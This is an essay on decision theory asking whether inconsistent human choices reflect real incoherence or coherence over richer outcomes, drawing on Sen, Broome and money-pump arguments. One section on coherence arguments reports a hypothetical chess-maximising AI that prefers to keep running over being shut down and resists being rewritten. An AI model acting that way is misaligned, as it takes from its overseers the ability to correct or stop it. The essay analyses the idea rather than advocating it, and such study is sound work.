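# Whether inconsistent human choices are real incoherence or coherence over richer outcomes

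## Preferences, outcomes and the two arguments that depend on them

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and ought to choose, among options. Its standard account of rational choice, expected utility theory, lets people want anything, such as money, quiet or revenge. It constrains only how their preferences fit together, and decision theorists call preferences that meet these constraints coherent.

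Human choices often seem incoherent. Someone picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A, or reverses a choice because somebody has reworded the options. Psychologists and economists have collected such cases since the 1950s. One reply is that the choosers were coherent all along and the observer described their options too crudely. They may have cared about regret, the other options available, or their reasons for choosing, and including these concerns in the description removes the conflict. This reply is sometimes clearly right, but its weakness is that, with enough ingenuity, anyone can use it to defend any set of choices. The question also matters to writers on artificial intelligence, because some of them predict how advanced AI will behave from the disadvantages of incoherence, and others respond by citing human behavior.

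### The basic terms

To prefer tea to coffee is to find tea more desirable or choice-worthy, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference. On this definition, preference is an attitude, and a person's choices are only evidence of it. Many economists instead use revealed preference, on which preferring tea is only a disposition to choose it. The difference matters when choices conflict. If preference is a judgment, a tired customer who points at the wrong jar has made an odd choice without having odd preferences. It is much harder to explain the choice that way if preference is just a pattern in choices.

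A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. A café that serves tea and coffee on Monday and adds hot chocolate on Tuesday has offered two different menus, even though tea and coffee are on both.

An outcome is what a choice leads to, described in whatever detail the theory allows preferences to depend on. Going out without an umbrella leads to a wet walk or a dry one, depending on the weather. A theorist might count a wet walk on Tuesday and a wet walk on Wednesday as one outcome or as two. The grain of the description is how finely the theorist distinguishes outcomes. Redescription means splitting one outcome into several, so that choices that seemed to conflict no longer do.

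Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to driving, should prefer the train to driving. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. Such cycles can arise easily. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference a single lump makes, so she prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because she wants to limit her sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes sweet coffee, so she prefers three lumps to one.

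A framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in wording that leaves the described facts the same. For example, a shopper buys yoghurt labelled 95% fat-free but passes over the same yoghurt when it is labelled 5% fat. The shopper has broken the rule of "descriptive invariance", which Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig include in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) in a table of consistency rules that researchers have treated as standards of rationality.

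### Four axioms and a theorem

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory compares lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries. A traveller might like Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

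1. Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or finding them equally good. This is less innocent than it looks. It isn't obvious that anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.
2. Transitivity: the rule above, extended to cover ties. If she finds Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, she finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam.
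3. Continuity: some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good, to her, as Bangkok for certain. So no outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for the sake of something better. Many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
4. Independence: if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. The part that the two lotteries share makes no difference.

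Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a way to assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities. For a lottery L that gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

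EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If Amsterdam and Cardiff are instead given utilities 1 and 5, Bangkok's is 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The traveller's preferences determine the relative spacing of the three cities, but the end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

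Results like this are called representation theorems because they establish when numbers can represent a set of preferences. On the weaker reading of the theory, described in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023), the traveller acts as if she were maximising utility, whatever is going on in her head and even if she has never heard of utility. Numbers can't represent the preferences of an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

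The theorem assumes a given set of outcomes. The axioms don't specify which differences between events make them different outcomes. So preferences are coherent, meaning they satisfy the axioms, only relative to a stated way of distinguishing outcomes.

### A money pump

The traditional argument that cyclic preferences harm the person who has them is that a trader could take her money and give her nothing for it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a penny to swap the option she has for the one she prefers. She starts with A and ten pence.

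| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Because she prefers | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and a penny | C | C to A | 9p |
| 2 | C and a penny | B | B to C | 8p |
| 3 | B and a penny | A | A to B | 7p |

She has A again and is three pence poorer. She agreed to every swap, but would have been better off refusing them all. The trader can now start over. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts every trade and ends up with what she had at the start but less money.

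In Gustafsson's example, a dean in 1955 offers a job candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher title when it means $500 less in salary, but the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. His preferences therefore form a cycle. If he pays a $20 bribe for each swap to a contract he prefers, three swaps return him to the contract he started with, $60 poorer.

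An agent who knows which offers are coming can avoid the pump. She sees that the second swap would lead to the third, and so back to A. She prefers C to A, so she makes the first swap, for C, and stops. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The agent holds A, and the trader first invites her to pay a penny and leave with A. If she declines, he offers her B in exchange for A, and if she declines that too, he offers her C. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C. Knowing this, she would take B at the middle offer, because she prefers B to C. Her opening choice is therefore between B and A minus a penny. If the penny is small enough, she pays it, although she could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

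### The same outcome again?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. He wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home. For him, being at home after a visit to Paris is a different outcome from never having left, and he paid for that difference, so he has lost nothing he wanted. He looks like a victim only if we describe outcomes by his location alone, because he has then paid two fares to end up where he started.

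A record of where he went and what he paid can't distinguish him from someone with cyclic preferences. The difference is whether he regards what he holds at the end as the same thing he held at the start. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes an agent who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. (Steve Omohundro had used the same three cities to illustrate a cycle, as Yudkowsky (2017) reports in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.) If an outcome is the state of the world at a moment, the agent spent $150 for nothing, but if it is a whole course of events, the agent may simply like travelling in a circle. Ngo points out that even on the first reading the agent doesn't return to quite the same state, because it is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburnt.

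Defending choices by describing the outcomes in more detail starts to seem unconvincing when the added details are trivial. Ngo also considers someone who refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later. Strictly speaking, the second offer leads to a new outcome, having an ice cream and remembering having refused one. Ngo would still take the two choices as evidence of incoherence because people ordinarily ignore details that small, although the axioms don't require them to.

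The two kinds of case can be distinguished, at least on paper. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines preferring a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. The payments never end, but nobody is exploiting the commenter, who is paying to wear the right shirt each day. The case is different if, for next Monday alone, the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. A trader in tickets for that Monday's shirt can then move the person from red to yellow to green and charge $1 for the return to red. If the person cares only about money and which shirt they wear on which day, they have lost $1 and gained nothing.

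Every test of coherence depends on a decision about which outcomes count as the same. An observer who finds a cycle in choices among A, B and C has assumed that A is the same outcome whether the alternative is B or C. Framing effects count as inconsistent only if both wordings describe the same outcome. Tests of independence rely on the assumption that winning nothing is the same outcome whether or not the chooser turned down a certain prize to take the gamble. Gustafsson accepts that without some restriction on how finely outcomes may be divided, no sequence of choices would ever count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, so anyone using his rule has to know something about which preferences are reasonable before testing for coherence.

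### Two arguments about competent agents

Coherence pressure is any force that makes an agent more coherent. Grace sees three main routes for it. An agent may have reason to fix preferences that make it lose things it values, the designers or selection process behind an agent may favour coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. But an incentive may have no effect. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, gives rough conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, want to avoid the loss, and be able to change its own preferences.

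The argument from human incoherence uses people as its test case. As Thorstad observes in *Accuracy and Coherence*, human cognition is remarkably successful by many measures. Yet humans are not especially coherent. In a 1974 study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites, 17 of 29 subjects chose between lotteries in a way that violates independence. Such lapses also seem to do people little harm. Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles for a person who had been continually exploited through intransitive choices, and found none. On this argument, an agent can be highly competent without being coherent, and coherence pressure must be weak, since people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. Advanced AI might then stay incoherent too. The argument requires human incoherence to be real, because if people are coherent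 over richer outcomes, they are not an example of competence without coherence.

Bales reconstructs the coherence argument from work by Omohundro and Yudkowsky in three premises. The first is that a trader could offer any agent that violates one of the four axioms a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, because people, AI systems and selection will all have pushed it strongly towards competence, and being exploitable would make it less competent. Together these imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and so, by the representation theorem, will act as if it were maximising expected utility. The third premise is that knowing this helps predict what the AI will do. Yudkowsky allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a powerful AI might still look coherent to humans,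 who would be unable to spot its remaining lapses.

If the prediction is right, it bears on whether an AI would accept correction or shutdown. Bales mentions a utility function that assigns 1 to each chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Suppose an AI with that function expects to win a thousand more games if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off. It then prefers running to shutdown, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. It disfavours correction for a similar reason. If the operators propose to rewrite it to care about draughts, it evaluates that future by its present utility function and prefers to stay as it is, because the rewrite would lead to less chess. Ngo makes the general point that the more capable an agent is of carrying out its utility function, the more value it will place on preserving that function.

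On Bales's account, the case for expecting an AI to seek survival requires not only coherence but also goals that apply across long times and large areas and that are hard to satisfy. The case still depends on the AI having a settled ranking of running and shutdown, which it would lack if its preference between them changed with the wording of the question.

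## The guest who takes the smaller piece of cake

Two people are sharing a cake, and the one who chooses first follows the rule, which many parents teach, of not taking the biggest piece. When there are small, medium and large pieces, she takes the medium one. When there are only small and medium pieces, she takes the small one. Both choices follow her rule, but she can seem to have no settled view about how much cake she wants, because she picks medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second.

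The economist Amartya Sen used this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to attack the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have stayed away if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both examples matter because the choices seem reasonable even though they break one of the least demanding rules in the theory of choice. The examples are invented, so they are not evidence of how often people choose this way.

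### The contraction property

The contraction property is the requirement that whatever an agent chooses from a larger menu, she also chooses from any smaller menu that contains it. Economists also call it Chernoff's condition or property α. In an example from Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should still pick the apple when the orange is gone. She didn't want the orange anyway. In symbols, if C(S) is the set of options the agent chooses from menu S:

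If T ⊆ S, x ∈ T and x ∈ C(S), then x ∈ C(T).

Both of Sen's characters break this rule.

| | Larger menu | Choice | Smaller menu | Required choice | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | small, medium, large | medium | small, medium | medium | small |
| Tea | tea, cocaine, not going | not going | tea, not going | not going | tea |

An agent who always takes the option she ranks highest can't violate the contraction property. If the medium piece is at least as good as both the small and the large, it is still at least as good as the small when the large is removed. So the guest isn't following any ranking of small, medium and large. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this makes the contraction property more basic than transitivity. An agent must have preferences between pairs of options before those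 preferences can be transitive.

Politeness can also produce a cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) gives an example, credited to Sen, in which a host offers a guest two desserts and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one, so his preferences seem to form a cycle. If the host offered all three desserts, any choice would violate the contraction property, because the guest turns down each dessert in one of the pairs.

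The guest's manners allow him to take the big apple and leave the orange because, even if he likes apples better than oranges, he has no reason to think that everyone else does. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) makes this point about a similar case. When the choice is between two apples, he can safely assume that his host would also like the bigger one.

### Norms and information

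The cake and tea examples involve different mechanisms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish them by asking whether the chooser's concern can be stated without mentioning the menu. The guest's concern can't, because "don't take the largest piece" doesn't identify a piece to avoid until we know what the pieces are. They call this a menu-dependent criterion. The visitor doesn't want to have tea with someone who uses cocaine, and that concern stays the same whatever the menu. The menu changes how much she knows about her host, so this is a case of menu-dependent information.

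In 1957, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an earlier example of menu-dependent information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered steak or fish and orders the fish. The waiter then says the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak.

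If a friend had warned the visitor about the cocaine beforehand, she would presumably have refused a plain invitation to tea too, and her two choices would have been consistent. The guest's choices differ even though she already knows everything relevant about the cake. Baccelli adds that the order of the invitations matters. A visitor who hears about the cocaine first and is later invited to tea alone will refuse both times, because she remembers what she learned about her host. The contraction property applies to a set of menus in no particular order, so he thinks the tea case is only limited evidence against it.

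He also discusses a more awkward example, a man who fasts when there is plenty to eat but eats when there is hardly any food. The man thinks going without food is a fast only if he could have eaten well. Baccelli suggests that the man's basic preference is between menus. He would rather have plenty of food available, so that refusing it is his own decision, and that preference is consistent.

Redescription handles all of these cases by splitting an outcome. For the cake, Baccelli and Mongin suggest including what the other person gets. Taking the medium piece and leaving only the small one is then a different outcome from taking the medium piece when there is also a large one to leave. They also mention a more drastic option, which is to describe each piece only by its rank, so that the guest takes the next-to-largest piece both times. For the visitor, tea with someone who offered only tea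 becomes a different outcome from tea with someone who also offered cocaine. The cycle of desserts disappears in the same way once the big apple counts as two outcomes:

big apple, leaving an orange > orange > small apple > big apple, leaving a smaller apple

### Two formal models

Bossert and Suzumura add norms, such as the guest's manners, to the theory of choice. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids anyone to take from that menu. The norm must permit at least one option on every menu. An agent's choices are rational, given the norm, if there is some ranking on which she always takes the best of the permissible options. If the list is empty, this is the ordinary theory of choice.

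The norm forbids the guest from taking the largest piece of cake. When there are three pieces, she may take the small or the medium, and she takes the medium. When there are two, she may take only the small. On this account, she always prefers more cake to less, but the norm limits which pieces she may take.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who would never take the last pear from a tray may take the last mango if he loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. Some menu-dependent concerns also don't forbid any option. Luce and Raiffa described an arbitrator who settles disputes partly by comparing how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. This comparison depends on which settlements are possible, but it doesn't rule any of them out.

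Their own model is more flexible. Taking the same fruit from two different trays counts as two options only if the trays differ in a way the chooser cares about. For someone who doesn't want to take the last of anything, taking the last mango is a different option from taking one of several. He can dislike being rude and still prefer the last mango to a pear.

Walter Bossert had earlier developed a model that suits the tea case, which Baccelli and Mongin set out. In this model an option is the set of outcomes it might lead to. The visitor's ranking, from best to worst, is:

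1. tea in a home where nobody uses cocaine
2. not going
3. tea in a home where people use cocaine
4. taking cocaine

If her host mentions only tea, accepting might lead to the first outcome or the third. Baccelli and Mongin also assume that she prefers this uncertain prospect to not going, so she accepts. If her host also offers cocaine, accepting tea can lead only to the third outcome, which she likes less than not going, so the same preferences lead her to decline.

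### Satisfying a rule vacuously

In both models the agent now satisfies the contraction property, but Baccelli and Mongin find that she satisfies it only vacuously, meaning that the property's condition never applies to her.

In the model with norms, the restated property applies only to options that are permissible on both menus. The guest took the medium piece from three, but when there are only two pieces, the medium one is the largest and the norm forbids it, so the property doesn't require her to take it. In Bossert's model, the visitor who hears only about tea chooses between an uncertain tea and not going. Once she knows about the cocaine, the uncertain tea is no longer available. The shorter menu is therefore not part of the longer one, and the property doesn't apply.

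Baccelli and Mongin consider this a weak victory. They want the axiom, applied to properly described outcomes, to imply that a guest who takes the medium piece from three must take the small one from two. The counterexample would then become evidence for the axiom. As things stand, her choices are merely consistent with it. They compare this to a scientist who responds to a failed prediction by arguing that the experiment never met the conditions of the law. The scientist may be right, but has set the result aside without explaining it. Still, they credit both models with turning an anecdote into part of a general theory, and they rate redescription higher here than in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, where they think it fails.

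Their complaint is fair for these particular choices. The guest's manners explain why she takes the small piece, and the contraction property adds nothing to that explanation. But the property can still rule out other choices in these models. Suppose the host cuts an extra, tiny piece, and the guest takes the small one from the four. The norm allows her the tiny, small or medium piece. Without the tiny piece it allows her the small or the medium, so she should take the small one again. If she takes the medium, as she does in the original example, she breaks the contraction property even after we allow for her manners. The visitor can fail in a similar way. Suppose she stays away when the host offers tea, coffee and cocaine, but comes for tea when the host offers only tea and cocaine. She knew about the cocaine both times, so unless she learned something from the offer of coffee, Bossert's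 model can't make her choices consistent.

Baccelli and Mongin also seem to be wrong that the property holds vacuously when they redescribe the pieces by rank. Under that description, the shorter menu (next-to-largest, largest) is part of the longer one (smallest, next-to-largest, largest), so the property applies, and the guest satisfies it by taking the next-to-largest piece from both. The weakness of this redescription is that it treats a next-to-largest sliver and a next-to-largest slab as the same outcome, so it fits only a guest who doesn't care how much cake she gets.

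### What an observer needs to know

Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". To decide whether someone's choices are consistent, we have to refer to something outside the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms.

One reply is that the examples only show the danger of describing options badly, since the usual conditions hold again once we describe them well. Bossert and Suzumura take a conciliatory version of this view and say that their theory and Sen's criticism can peacefully coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept the formal results but think they strengthen Sen's case. A theorist can split the medium piece into two outcomes only if she already knows that the guest cares about manners, and which manners, and this is the knowledge Sen said an observer needs. A theorist who had never heard of the custom would list small, medium and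 large, and would find a violation of the usual conditions.

Baccelli reaches a similar position by separating two claims in Sen's work. The first is that every formal consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. The second is that such a condition applies only under some assumptions about what the chooser prefers. He argues that a close look at the examples casts doubt on the first claim, because the exceptions tend to disappear when we identify what the person was really choosing between. Identifying that requires knowing her preferences, which supports the second claim. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, would rather not split the outcomes more finely and instead accept that requirements such as transitivity don't hold in every domain.

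If Sen is right, a violation alone cannot show that someone is incoherent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that it shows only that at least one of two hypotheses is false: that the observer has described the options in the way that matters to the chooser, or that the chooser is consistent over options described that way. Since people can have endlessly many concerns, an observer can never be certain of having included them all. They therefore recommend concluding only that the choices are incoherent if the observer's account of the person's concerns is correct and complete. They reject both the view that a violation proves irrationality and the view that some hidden concern must always explain it.

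With cake, an observer can at least look for evidence beyond the two original choices. Baccelli and Mongin think that asking the person can work in cases this simple. The observer could also offer the guest a small and a medium piece when she is alone. If she held back only out of politeness, she should now take the medium one. If she still takes the small one, and still takes the medium one when there are three, manners don't explain her choices.

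## Maurice's holidays and the objection that any choices can be made coherent

The philosopher John Broome described a man called Maurice in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and philosophers have debated the example ever since. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He sees choosing Rome over mountaineering as cultured, not cowardly. So he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home.

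Like the polite guest, Maurice can explain himself, and his explanation suggests a redescription. It splits home into two outcomes, according to what he turned down:

home, having declined Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having declined the mountains

No outcome appears twice in this ranking, so the preferences no longer form a cycle. Filipović points out that cases like Maurice's are easy to construct, because they need only two considerations, one of which matters in some pairs of options and not in others. Cities bore Maurice whatever the alternative, but staying at home is cowardly only when he could have gone mountaineering.

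Filipović also imagines Herb, who is harder to sympathise with. Herb buys shares and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when he could have Renault. Herb can copy Maurice's defence exactly:

Fiat, having declined Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat, having declined Volkswagen

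Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can split A in the same way, so the defence doesn't depend on any fact about cars or shares.

### A utility function for any choices

The method also works for menus of any size. Let S be a menu and c(S) the option that someone chooses from it. Replace each option x on the menu with the pair (x, S), meaning "x, when the menu was S". Then define a utility function:

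u(x, S) = 1 if x = c(S)

u(x, S) = 0 otherwise

On every menu, the chosen option has utility 1 and the others have utility 0, so the person always chooses the option with the highest utility. The proof works for every possible pattern of choice. If she chooses differently from the same menu on two days, we can add the date to each option's label.

For Maurice, the function looks like this:

| Menu | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
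|---|---|---|
| home, Rome | home | Rome |
| Rome, mountaineering | Rome | mountaineering |
| mountaineering, home | mountaineering | home |

Home has utility 1 in the first row and 0 in the last, but there is no conflict, because these are now different outcomes.

We can do the same for gambles by labelling each prize with its gamble and the menu that gamble was on, then giving utility 1 to every prize in the chosen gamble and 0 to every other prize. The chosen gamble has expected utility p₁ × 1 + … + pₙ × 1 = 1, and the rejected gambles have expected utility 0. So even someone whose choices seem to violate independence is maximising expected utility over the labelled prizes.

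A utility function built this way is useless for prediction. If all three of Maurice's options were available at once, each would have a new label, so we couldn't use the function to work out which he would choose. Decision theorists noticed this problem long before Broome. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that, after such a redescription, "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that the theory becomes empty without constraints on how we interpret consequences.

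The philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory and thinks this is right. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way, and a general theory of how to pursue goals shouldn't require that agent to do something else. He suspects that much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want a utility function over material goods, from which they can derive laws of supply and demand. Philosophers usually use the term for a function that represents everything the agent ultimately cares about.

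Schwarz is right that such an agent is possible. But the proof shows only that some utility function fits Maurice's choices, and the function it uses doesn't describe Maurice's goals. That function gives the same utility to his quiet week at home and his frightening week in the mountains, because he chose each of them from some menu.

### Broome's dilemma

Broome's target was a view of rationality that comes from David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. A moderate Humean believes that no preference is irrational in itself, but that preferences can be irrational in combination, for example by forming a cycle. An extreme Humean believes that rationality permits any combination of preferences at all. Broome argued that the moderate position is unstable. Mamou reconstructs his argument in seven steps,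 which come to roughly this:

1. Maurice seems rational, but his preferences are intransitive if home is a single outcome.
2. A moderate Humean who wants to keep transitivity can defend him by splitting home.
3. If there are no limits on splitting, Herb and everyone else can use the same defence, and transitivity rules out no choices.
4. To prevent this, the moderate Humean must either forbid some splits or require people to be indifferent between some of the resulting outcomes.
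5. Either way, she is calling a preference irrational even though it is consistent with all the person's other preferences.

A moderate Humean can't accept the last step, because she believes that only inconsistency makes preferences irrational. So, in Broome's words, she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome was willing to give up being a Humean, and he offered two remedies. The principle of individuation counts two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and as the same outcome otherwise. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. The rational requirement of indifference allows outcomes to be distinguished as finely as anyone likes, but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless there is a justifier between them.

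Suppose that having turned down Volkswagen rather than Renault is not a justifier. Under the principle of individuation, Herb's two Fiat outcomes are really one, and his preferences form a cycle again. Under the requirement of indifference, they remain two outcomes, but he has to find them equally good. He doesn't, and if he did while keeping his other preferences, he would have a new inconsistency:

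Fiat, having declined Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat, having declined Volkswagen = Fiat, having declined Renault

Broome regarded the two remedies as essentially the same condition. For Maurice, both depend on whether it really would be cowardly to decline the mountains and stay at home. If it would, staying at home is a worse outcome when he has declined the mountains, and this difference gives him his justifier.

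It is hard to say what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes Maurice's reason for going mountaineering. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. He wouldn't watch a documentary about Rome, so he feels silly only when he has turned down the mountains. Filipović sees no way to decide whether feeling silly is a justifier without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, which the justifier was supposed to settle. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't count, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him, and it isn't clear what he would gain by that.

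In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds a different fault in Broome's principle. Some outcomes might be so unlike each other that it would be irrational either to prefer one or to be indifferent between them. Since no preference between them would be rational, Broome's principle would treat them as the same outcome, even though they are very different. Gustafsson's own rule therefore treats outcomes as the same only when rationality requires indifference between them.

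Schwarz rejects both rules. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two £10 notes that differ only in their serial numbers, but a collector of even numbers pays a penny to swap one for the other. Under either rule, the notes are the same outcome, so the collector has paid for nothing and violated expected utility theory. Schwarz would say that she acted as she should, given what she wants, but that her desire is irrational. This seems the better description. It also means that a critic of Herb has to choose between objecting that his preferences conflict and objecting that he cares about something not worth caring about.

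### Three rules for splitting outcomes

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak sorted the proposed limits on redescription into three rules, all of which Baccelli and Mongin quote. The rules come from Broome, James Dreier and Philip Pettit, although Buchak worded the last two herself.

| Basis of the rule | Two outcomes are different if and only if | Can Maurice split home? | Can Herb split Fiat? |
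|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiers (Broome) | they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one | Yes, if staying would really be cowardly | Only if his hatred is a good reason |
| Actual preferences (Dreier) | the agent actually prefers one | Yes, if he prefers home without the cowardice | Yes, if he actually prefers one Fiat outcome |
| Properties (Pettit) | they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid | Yes, if he wants to avoid being a coward | Yes, if he wants to avoid choosing Fiat over Volkswagen |

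Pettit's rule reflects his view that people want things because of their properties. Mamou illustrates this with John, who would like to go to the cinema tonight but knows that his mother will be disappointed if he does. The evening out has one property he wants and one he doesn't, and describing the option only as "cinema" leaves out both.

Baccelli and Mongin object to all three rules. They find Broome's ambiguous, because a preference can be rational in the thin sense of fitting the person's other attitudes, or in the thick sense of being worth having. For the guest who takes the smaller piece of cake, the thin question is whether her choices make sense given that she wants to be polite, and the thick question is whether politeness was appropriate, and perhaps whether it is a good institution at all. They also endorse an objection by Dreier. Even if cowardice would justify Maurice's choices,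 it doesn't show that he is rational unless it is his reason for making them. Another man might make the same three choices without noticing that they conflict.

Dreier's rule avoids this objection because it concerns the actual chooser's preferences, but applying it requires finding out what those preferences are. Baccelli and Mongin separate two questions, whether the person distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does and whether he ranks them as the theorist supposes. For example, Maurice might recognise that staying at home would be cowardly but not mind. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's, because the properties a person wants are the reasons for his preferences, so the two rules should lead to the same redescription. If they had to choose a rule, they would take Dreier's and use Broome's only as a substitute, when the reason is obvious from the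 choices or there is no practical way to investigate.

But they think none of the rules repairs redescriptions that theorists have carried out badly. One of their complaints is that theorists often split only the outcome that was causing trouble. They direct this at a treatment of gambles, but it fits Maurice too. If he likes how cultured he seems when he chooses Rome over the mountains, Rome needs splitting as much as home does. When we split all three options, his preferences become:

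- home, having declined Rome > Rome, having declined home
- Rome, having declined the mountains > mountaineering, having declined Rome
- mountaineering, having declined home > home, having declined the mountains

No outcome appears in more than one line, so transitivity doesn't constrain these preferences. We got the ranking of four outcomes only because we split home in two and left the other options whole.

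### Dreier's test

Even that tidy ranking commits Maurice to more than his three choices. If he prefers home, having declined Rome, to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, then by transitivity he also prefers home, having declined Rome, to mountaineering. He can never make that choice. When he has to choose between home and mountaineering, staying at home means declining the mountains. Dreier calls preferences like this non-practical, because they concern alternatives that no real choice could offer. The ranking implies three of them:

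- home, having declined Rome > mountaineering
- Rome > home, having declined the mountains
- home, having declined Rome > home, having declined the mountains

Dreier's test is to ask Maurice whether he has these preferences. He can imagine staying at home without having been a coward, and compare that with a week in the mountains. If he would rather be at home, his redescribed preferences are transitive. If he would still rather be in the mountains, they form a cycle even after the split:

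mountaineering > home, having declined Rome > Rome > mountaineering

So transitivity isn't empty. It doesn't rule out any set of choices, but it does rule out some combinations of choices and answers. Dreier's solution is Humean because it depends on whether Maurice minds cowardice, not on whether cowardice is worth minding.

Mamou tries to show that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because in Rome she would be homesick, knowing that she could have stayed. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she apparently fails the test, because she has no reason to prefer staying at home, having declined Rome, over going skiing.

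She fails only because the test splits the wrong option. Her feelings about home don't depend on the alternative, but her feelings about Rome do. If we split Rome, her ranking is:

Rome, having declined the mountains > mountaineering > home > Rome, having declined home

The test is now whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. She presumably would, since she loves Rome more than skiing and skiing more than home.

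Alanis, Mamou's other character, is like Mauricette except that she would rather stay home, having declined Rome, than ski, because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes the test designed for Maurice, but Mamou thinks she passes for the wrong reason, since her choices depend on how Rome compares with home. This example seems weaker. Her preferences don't conflict once we split both home and Rome, so a test of consistency ought to pass her, whether or not it identifies her reasons.

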